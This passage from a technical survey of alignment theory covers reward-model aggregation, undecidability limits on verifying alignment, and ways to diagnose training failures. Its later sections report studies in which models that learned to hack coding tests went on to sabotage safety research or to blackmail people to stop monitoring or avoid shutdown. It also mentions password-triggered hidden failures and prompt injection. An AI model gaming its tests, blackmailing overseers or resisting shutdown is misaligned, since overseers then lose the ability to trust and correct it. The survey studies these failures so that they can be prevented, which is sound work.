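Changing the mix of comparisons can also make the reward model respect unanimous preferences. In the four-answer example, comparing C with D nine times as often as the other pairs is enough. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a general result for linear rewards. Suppose the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly over every direction in which answers' features can differ. If at least two people's feature weights point in different directions, the fitted reward then respects every unanimous preference, including those about answers outside the training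 data.

Because such comparisons are symmetric, one person's loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that person's weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose everyone likes a change in direction x, but θ gives it a negative reward. Reflecting θ across the plane perpendicular to x keeps its length the same and reduces its angle to everyone's weights. This lowers everyone's loss, so the original θ was not optimal.

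Both conditions on the comparisons matter. Even if all directions have equal weight, unanimity can fail when differences along one feature are longer than differences along another. The lengths can vary, but they must be unrelated to direction. Developers can meet this condition by rescaling every difference before computing the loss. To cover the directions evenly, they may need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

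Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions. If 60% of people share one set of weights and 40% share another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 60% exactly, but minimizing the loss produces a compromise between the two sets. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, because the reward would have to jump from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the majority changed.

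### Changing the rule

Ge and colleagues keep the linear rewards and the data but change how the rule combines preferences. Training on majority labels restores majority consistency but not unanimity. They prove that no rule based only on majorities can guarantee unanimity when the reward has to be linear.

The proof by Ge and colleagues uses nine answers with four features. One answer, K, has 1/5 of each feature, and each of the others has a single feature at 1 or −1 and the rest at 0. A linear reward gives K a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest weight in absolute size. One of the other answers has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so every linear reward ranks some answer above K. For each answer that could rank above K, Ge and colleagues construct a group of five voters who all prefer K to it. All these groups have the same majorities,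 and in each of them K beats every other answer by majority. A rule based only on majorities therefore gives every group the same ranking, and in at least one group that ranking puts an answer above K even though all five voters prefer K.

The proposed solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), also uses the list of unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers only answers that some choice of weights can place there while respecting every unanimous preference, and it picks the one that wins the most majority contests. LCPO satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency. In the four-answer example, it returns A, B, D, C, which is the majority's ranking.

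Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that LCPO returns nothing if no set of weights respects every unanimous preference, which can happen when people's own rankings aren't linear. They instead add an adjustable number to each answer's reward, much as AuxDPO does, and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as possible. New answers have no such adjustment, so the final method also penalizes mistakes the linear part makes on its own.

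They tested that linear part on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each topic. Each trial used 500 topics and 768 features. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences, compared with 0.44% and 1.7% for their method. Both methods used the same features and comparisons, so capacity alone can't explain most of the reversals. But the test counted mistakes on the training comparisons, and their method directly targets those mistakes, so its advantage may be smaller on new statements.

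### Why the failure has no single cause

The reversal disappears when the model class is unrestricted, so the ideal-conditions test does not classify it as an objective-level failure. It seems to be a capacity failure, since a more flexible function of the same features would remove it. However, the way Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss suggests the opposite. The part due to representation is zero whenever the features distinguish all the answers, as they do in the four-answer example, so the whole excess is attributed to combining preferences.

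| Rewards | Rule or loss | Comparisons | Unanimity | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bradley–Terry | All pairs equally | Can fail | Can fail |
| Unrestricted | Bradley–Terry | All pairs equally | Holds | Can fail |
| Linear | Bradley–Terry | Even directions, equal lengths | Holds | Can fail |
| Linear | Bradley–Terry on majority labels | All pairs equally | Can fail | Holds |
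| Linear | LCPO | All pairs equally | Holds | Holds |

The reversal requires a restricted model class, a loss that trades one comparison against another, and comparisons that favour some directions over others. Changing any one of these in the right way removes the reversal, so no single one is the real cause. DPO's failures under limited capacity have the same structure, since the shares of comparisons matter there only because the policy class is too small. These conditions also overlap, because choosing different comparisons changes both the data and the objective.

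Each of these changes has practical limits. The model's size has to increase with the variety of answers, and covering the answers evenly is hard when they have thousands of features. LCPO requires knowing which preferences are unanimous. This is realistic for three written principles but much less so for a large population in which each person makes only a few comparisons.

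## Do undecidability results show that alignment is impossible?

The impossibility results discussed so far concern particular kinds of objectives, data or rules. Some papers argue that theorems about computation rule out alignment altogether, even if everyone agrees on what a system should do. Evaluating this claim requires answering three separate questions: whether an aligned system exists, whether training can find one, and whether anyone can check that a given system is aligned. The answers can differ. For example, a forgotten password exists and is easy to check, but it may be practically impossible to find. Nearly all of the theorems are about whether alignment can be checked.

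### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved in 1953 that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. "Answers every prompt acceptably" is such a property, provided someone has defined "acceptably".

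The proof relies on the halting problem. Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. Now suppose that someone had a perfect checker for acceptable answers, and that Q is a chatbot that passes. Build a new chatbot that responds to any prompt by first running M on w, then ignoring the result and answering as Q would. If M stops, the new chatbot gives exactly Q's answers. If M never stops, the new chatbot never answers, so it fails. The checker's verdict would reveal whether M stops, so no such checker can exist. (If silence counts as acceptable, the same argument works with an unacceptable chatbot in place of Q.)

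The theorem assumes that some programs have the property, so it can't show that no aligned system exists. It doesn't cover training either. Even for checking programs, it rules out only a method that gives the right verdict on every one. The acceptable chatbots in the proof are all copies of Q with a pointless computation in front, and a developer could reject all of them and use Q.

### Systems built to be checked

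Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that developers should build alignment into a system's design rather than try to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. Developers would start from components with proven properties and combine them using operations that preserve those properties. For example, a network meant to output a probability might output any number, but adding a final step that maps every number into the range 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, whatever the network has learned. The operations need their own proofs because combining safe components can produce an unsafe system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) cites a result by McCullough that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

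Melo and colleagues also describe a filter for any system that always stops. The filter applies a judge function to each output and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge function accepts. Every output of the filtered system therefore passes the judge function, without anyone having to analyse the network. They acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main difficulty. An error in it is an error in the objective, which the filter can't correct.

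Accepting only checkable programs excludes some safe behaviour, though perhaps none that anyone wants. If a mechanical procedure never certifies an unsafe program, and every prompt has at least two known acceptable answers, we can list the certified programs and build a new one that answers the nth prompt with an acceptable answer different from the nth program's. The new program is always acceptable, but it behaves differently from every certified program. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related limit on capability. Under its formal definitions, an accurate and trusted system cannot solve some problems that people can solve with provable correctness.

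### Programs that halt and networks that are finite

Guaranteeing that an AI halts is not enough to make its alignment decidable, despite the title of the published version of Melo and colleagues' paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). For any M and w, we can build a chatbot that runs M on w for as many steps as the prompt has characters, then gives an unacceptable answer if M has stopped and an acceptable one otherwise. This chatbot always halts, but it is acceptable on every prompt only if M never stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. The 2024 paper's example of a decidable network also fixes the input length at L bits, so a checker can try all 2^L inputs.

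| What the checker must handle | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| Any program, all inputs | No |
| Programs that always halt, all inputs of any length | No |
| Programs that always halt, one given input | Yes, by running the program |
| Programs that always halt, all inputs of a fixed length | Yes, but trying every input takes exponential time |

Trying every input is infeasible for a language model, since a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible versions. Other methods use the structure of the network, but they have limits too. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, draws on a 2017 result by Katz and others that checking even simple properties of networks with ReLU units is NP-hard. This means that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.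 Agarwal points out that this is the relevant limit for deployed language models, since Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to systems with fixed context windows and finite precision.

NP-hardness is about the networks that are hardest to check, and many are easier. In Agarwal's experiment, a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast method that computes guaranteed bounds on the output could certify at most 49% of the square. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the impossibility, but 32 ReLU units divide a plane into at most 529 regions, and the output is linear in each, so a computer could check them all exactly in a moment. The method failed to certify the rest of the square either because its bounds were too loose or because the network broke the rule there.

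### Finite tests and unlimited inputs

Agarwal's other theorem is that, for any finite set of tests, an aligned system and a misaligned one can both pass, because some inputs remain untried. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 when its input x is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only between those two values, so tests elsewhere can't distinguish them. But the developer knows that the standard is 0.05, and a single test at x = 0.05 separates the two systems. Reading θ from the system's parameters would require no tests.

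The theorem is more convincing for a system that could have a hidden failure anywhere, such as a chatbot that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password. If testers see only its outputs, no finite number of tests can prove it safe on unlimited inputs.

Tests can still support a probabilistic guarantee. A system that fails on a share p of prompts passes n randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Passing 3,000 tests therefore rules out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, regardless of the system's size or the number of possible prompts. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's tests on held-out requirements use similar reasoning.) The guarantee covers only the distribution that the tests came from. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests, and a system within that limit could still fail 1,000 times in a billion uses.

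### Systems that modify themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, arguing that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive system infallibly, completely and in reasonable time, even if the system is finite. For finite systems, the paper relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, and offers this as a reply to Melo and colleagues. But the paper concedes that exhaustive search can decide safety in one fixed finite structure, though this may take impossibly long. A developer who deploys one system on known hardware doesn't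 need a certificate for every possible configuration.

Another theorem in the paper concerns systems that rewrite themselves, with a rule Φ that turns each version of a program into the next. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ preserves this program's safety status". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

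That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is again about all programs at once. A chatbot that adds one approved reply every day never stops changing, and every version is safe. A more capable system could be designed to install only updates that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita considers both restricting Φ and requiring proofs, and accepts that the theorem no longer applies if Φ is restricted enough, but objects that these measures would block some improvements and some safe actions whose proofs are too long. The loss of capability may be large, but it doesn't make certification impossible.

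Proofs also weaken the paper's argument that the supervisor of a general system must be equally general, and so must need a supervisor of its own. Checking a proof is a simple mechanical task even when finding the proof is hard, so the checker can be much simpler than the system it checks. These theorems don't settle whether such proofs can be produced for a useful general system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular deployed system ever fails is an empirical question.

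### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement. In the model, N agents have different information about M objectives. They agree if, for each objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The lower bound counts the bits they exchange and treats computation as free, so faster computers don't reduce it. For some objectives and starting beliefs, it is of order

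M·N²·log(1/ε)

The logarithm appears because greater precision takes more digits. If Ann and Bob each hold a random number and must agree on the sum, each halving of ε requires about one more bit. With M unrelated objectives, they have to do this M times.

The factor N² is less well supported. The proof in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, adds up the bits that every pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. Each objective in the proof is a sum of numbers held by the agents. The agents could send their numbers to a coordinator, who would send back the total. This takes on the order of N·log(N/ε) bits per objective, far less than the bound when N is large.

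Even as stated, the bound requires agents to exchange a certain amount of information but does not prevent them from agreeing. With 100 agents, 10 objectives and ε = 0.01, that amount is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, ignoring constants. It becomes unmanageable if the number of objectives grows exponentially, for example if every possible situation has its own objective. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of values.

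Agents also need fewer messages if they have a common prior, meaning that they hold the same beliefs before they receive any private information. Without a common prior, Nayebi's algorithm for two agents and one objective needs on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. An earlier result by Aaronson shows that a common prior reduces this to 1/(δε²), whatever the value of D. For a million states and ε = δ = 0.1, the number of messages drops from about a million to 1,000, ignoring constants. The lower bound still holds with a common prior, because the 2025 proof already assumes one.

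Agents with limited computing power may need time exponential in D, because they have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling and can miss rare states. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. But a missed state only means that an error there could go unnoticed, not that there is an error or that training would exploit it. Nayebi still calls alignment "tractable in principle" if developers limit the objectives and use the structure of the task.

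### From theorems to sweeping conclusions

Some arguments do address whether training can find an aligned system. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This would matter if developers picked policies at random. For example, networks in which two particular weights are exactly equal also have measure zero, but a developer can get one by using the same weight twice, as image-recognition networks routinely do.

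Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, goes further and concludes that every useful neural network must fail catastrophically. Yao argues that large networks can approximate any continuous function, and that almost all smooth functions are dense with points where the output changes sharply. The second premise rests on a misreading of a theorem by Whitney, which describes the kinds of singularity that typical functions have but doesn't show that singularities are dense. For example, the singularities of a typical smooth curve are its peaks and troughs, which are isolated.

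The conclusion wouldn't follow from the theorem even if the premise were true. What a class of networks can approximate doesn't determine what each trained network does. The same class can approximate constant functions, but most useful networks aren't constant. Yao also uses "catastrophic" for any large change in output after a small change in input. By this definition, a thermostat that switches on at 20 degrees is catastrophic, while a chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous advice is not. Adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to an input fool a network, are good evidence that many existing networks are unstable, but they don't support corollaries such as the claim that any AI able to solve the alignment problem must be unaligned.

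*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Agarwal's theorems and other hardness results to support its claim that alignment is not solvable. It concedes that these are worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Großmann defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

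The step to "not solvable" combines two different worst cases. A safety guarantee has to cover the worst input one system might receive, whereas the hardness theorems concern the worst system a checker might receive. Developers can choose which system to build. Without that step, the case rests mostly on evidence that monitors miss attacks, that training relies on imperfect proxies, and that rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. This evidence is good reason to doubt that current methods can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but it doesn't prove that no method could.

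Großmann also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The objection is that the guarantee depends on the world model and the specification being right. The verifier's proof does not show whether the specification matches the true value U.

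## How can the cause of a failure in a trained model be found?

Arguments about ideal conditions can show whether a failure would remain if there were no errors from capacity, data or search. Nobody can remove all these errors from a real model, but developers can change one part of training, such as the loss, the data, the size of the model or the optimizer, keep the rest the same, and see whether the failure changes. If ten times as much data of the same kind makes no difference, a shortage of such data is probably not the cause. The over-optimization curves came from tests like this, in which the reward model's size and the number of comparisons were varied separately.

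*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, points out that symptoms such as over-optimization or gaming of tests can suggest which kind of proxy failure occurred but can't establish it on their own.

### When causes interact

Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time, and its loss and its data each have a flaw. The table shows two ways the flaws might combine.

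| What developers fix | Failure rate if it takes both flaws | Failure rate if either flaw is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Data only | 5% | 40% |
| Loss only | 5% | 40% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

If the failure requires both flaws, fixing either one seems to account for 35 of the 40 points, and together the fixes seem to account for more than the whole failure. The reversal of unanimous preferences was similar, since several different changes could each remove it. If either flaw is enough to cause the failure, fixing only one seems to make no difference. Testing all four combinations of fixed and unfixed flaws guards against both mistakes. Four parts of training with two versions each give 16 combinations, and each combination needs several runs because training the same model twice can give different results.

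In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that reward hacking has three interacting causes: a score that leaves out much of what people want, strong optimization, and the way models and their evaluators adapt to each other. If they are right, weakening any one of these might reduce hacking, so a researcher who tested only that one could mistake it for the whole cause.

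### A search with some of the tools removed

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared how training method and data affect sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. They tried each method for about 30 minutes on one GPU and built on those that scored best. A method's score was the geometric mean, over several benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result.

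| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Any training method, free choice of data | 26.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, free choice of data | 18.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, unaltered public datasets only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, free choice of data | 4.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and the KL term trains it to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Under "free choice", the agents could build examples from templates or the model's own answers, but not from benchmarks or larger models.

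Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters here, not the data. They use "objective" to mean the training method, including techniques such as editing the model's internal activations. All four runs used the same benchmarks as targets, so comparing them can't show whether those benchmarks match the true value.

They call the result "a case study rather than a general law". It covers one failure in one model, with one run per row, and they did not check whether the restricted runs' methods worked on other tests. The difference between 4.5% and 6.0% could be chance. The difference between 18.7% and 26.4% could also be chance, because in a related set of runs on the same model, with scores from 17.1% to 29.4%, repeating a condition changed the score by more than switching conditions did. The jump from 4.5% to 18.7% is harder to attribute to chance.

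The geometric mean also makes the data look less useful than it was. Supervised fine-tuning with free data closed 37.0% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and the low figure pulled down the mean. The unrestricted run closed 67.7% and 33.3% on the same two benchmarks.

No run used the KL term with public data alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that data generated by the model itself helps only when the loss can use it. If so, part of the gain from the KL term is also due to the data, and the missing run could show how much.

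### The same reward with a different prompt

A language model hacks its reward when, for example, it makes a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this on coding tasks also began to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, although the tasks did not reward either behavior. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become more broadly misaligned.

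In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted in the prompt at two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran, and returning the expected outputs directly. They then measured misalignment from 0 to 1 with an automated audit and two role-played scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague.

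With an ordinary prompt, the models that learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time and scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on misalignment. With a prompt that called hacking aligned behaviour, they scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Fixing the loopholes in the tests also prevented the rise in misalignment.

The hacking is an objective-level failure. The reward pays for passing wrong tests, so an exact optimizer with unlimited data would cheat too. The wider misalignment is a failure of generalization. The coding reward gives no weight to blackmail, so ideal conditions would leave the model's behaviour in that scenario undetermined, just as the CoinRun levels left it open whether the agent should seek the coin or the wall. (The prompt is part of the cases that training averages over, so strictly speaking the objective changed as well, though the reward did not.)

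*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a formula for why the prompt matters. It treats training as if it gave each response a reward of β log(q/π₀), ignoring a constant, where q is the probability that the flawed training signal favours for that response and π₀ is the response's probability before training. Suppose that q is 90% for hacking, and that the untrained model hacks 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt but 60% of the time when asked to. The implied reward for hacking is 4.5β under the ordinary prompt but only 0.4β under the prompt that asks for it. Asking for hacking already produces most of it, so training has less to change in the model.

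*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) reports a cleaner test with supervised fine-tuning, in which the training answers were the same in every condition and only the prompts differed. Asking for the bad behaviour during training made it less common afterwards under ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write code in C#, worked much worse, so the effect does not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In a test on sycophancy, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

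The models may still have learned the behaviour. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests that they might show it only when something in the context triggers it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found this pattern in two Qwen models, which hacked almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the same message before the coding tasks, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment. All four of these runs were worse than all five runs with the ordinary prompt, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and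 misalignment instead of breaking it. They also cite a replication by Golechha and others that found no measurable benefit from changing the prompt, so the effect of the prompt may depend on the model or the setup.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In 2025, AI models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training on other skills might have generalized badly, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They favour the third explanation. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools, so in other settings the model may have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science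 fiction about dangerous AI.

Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI acts well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
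| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The comparison between 15% and 3% is close to a controlled test, because the main difference between the datasets is how much the AI explains its choice. Both show the AI doing the right thing in the same kind of situation, and the results were similar when the datasets had the same number of transcripts. An exact imitator of either dataset would never misbehave in the training dilemmas, so the remaining 15% comes from how training carried over to new dilemmas, or from training that stopped short, and not from an objective that favoured blackmail.

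The advice data resembles the test less, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Yet it worked as well on the test as 28 times as much test-like data, and did better on a broader audit. This result depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra data. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

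These results show that different data can repair the failure, but a repair can work without reversing the original cause. Claude also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name, as if safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than AIs in general. This is more direct evidence for the gap. The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model. But that training used only environments meant to make the model harmless, so the improvement doesn't rule out harm from training on coding or other skills.

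They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking. The documents may have worked here and failed for Jose and Stastny partly because the later training rewarded good behaviour in this study and cheating in theirs, though the two studies also differ in their models and documents.

### Two sources of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often with benchmark scores in mind.

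Even if the text contains no errors, pretraining tends to produce some. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the task of sorting statements into valid and false ones, where half of the statements are valid text and half are random errors. Let v be the number of possible valid statements and e the number of possible false ones. The model sorts by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/e. Then

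hallucination rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − v/e − δ

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements and their actual share of the text. It is small for a well-calibrated model.

The proof splits twice the sorting error rate into the share of false statements accepted and the share of valid text rejected. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/e, so the first share is at most the total probability of those statements. The second share is within δ of the probability that the model gives to everything it rejects. Rejected valid statements contribute at most v/e of that probability, and the rest is on rejected false statements. The total probability of the accepted and rejected false statements can't exceed the hallucination rate.

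Telling true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, a model can't tell the right date from the other 364. The share of facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of how much the text leaves out. If that share is 20%, the theorem implies that a calibrated model trained on a billion examples has a hallucination rate of at least 19%. With a million examples, the minimum is only about 8%, because the bound has to allow more for chance.

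A model that copied the text's distribution exactly would make no errors, so this source of error would disappear under ideal conditions. The main cause is a shortage of data. The loss also contributes, because a model that said "I don't know" whenever it was asked about someone it had not read about would make no errors but would predict the text badly.

Limited capacity can also cause a failure. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data, so they attribute the difference to the model.

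The second source is an objective that rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined score answers this way. A model that exactly maximized such a score would guess whenever it had any chance of being right, so this failure comes from the objective.

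Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know". A guess that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.2, so it should answer.

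A model therefore invents a birthday only when it lacks the right date and its scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses. More data would lead it to give the right date, and better scoring would lead it to answer "I don't know". Since either change would stop the error, a test of just one would appear to have found the cause. The case that scoring contributes rests on an argument about incentives and a review of benchmarks. Retraining a model with only the scoring changed would test it directly.

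### Holding requirements out of training

To find the cause of a failure, researchers need a measure of it that training has not already optimized. Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

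Aligned-PAC learning formalizes this kind of check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua named it after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a model trained on a sample will do on new cases. They describe what people want as a population of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of cases and threshold for acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern smooth driving on ordinary roads and another collisions near hazards. Doing better than the threshold on one requirement can't make up for missing it on another.

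Developers draw some requirements for training and, after training, draw new ones to test the model. The excess on a requirement is how far the model's loss is above the threshold, or zero if it is below. The misalignment gap is the average squared excess over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. Looking at both averages helps narrow down the cause.

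| Training requirements | Fresh requirements | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Not met | Not met | Capacity, data or search, or requirements that conflict |
| Met | Not met | Generalization |
| Met | Met, but people still object to the behaviour | The choice of requirements |

With losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, the simplest method estimates the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

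8·log(4/δ)/ε²

fresh requirements and 1/ε cases for each, where δ is now the allowed chance of error. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 3,506 fresh requirements with ten cases each, plus the same number of draws from the training requirements. This is less precise than it sounds. A model that missed every fresh threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared excess of only 0.09, which is within the margin of error. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 350,000 requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in general.

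A pass-or-fail test requires much less testing. Suppose developers draw 60 fresh requirements and try 35 cases of each. If the model violates more than 10% of the requirements in the population by more than 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60. A model that only just meets its thresholds will probably fail as well, because chance will push some of its measured losses over the limit.

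Both tests assume that the fresh requirements are independent draws from one fixed population and that the model was finished before anyone drew them. Developers who use the results to improve the model need new requirements for the next test. Independence may be hard to achieve. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. They also leave open how many training requirements a model needs before its success carries over to new ones.

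The guarantee covers only the population the developers chose. If that population contains no requirement about stop signs, a car that rolls through them can pass every test.
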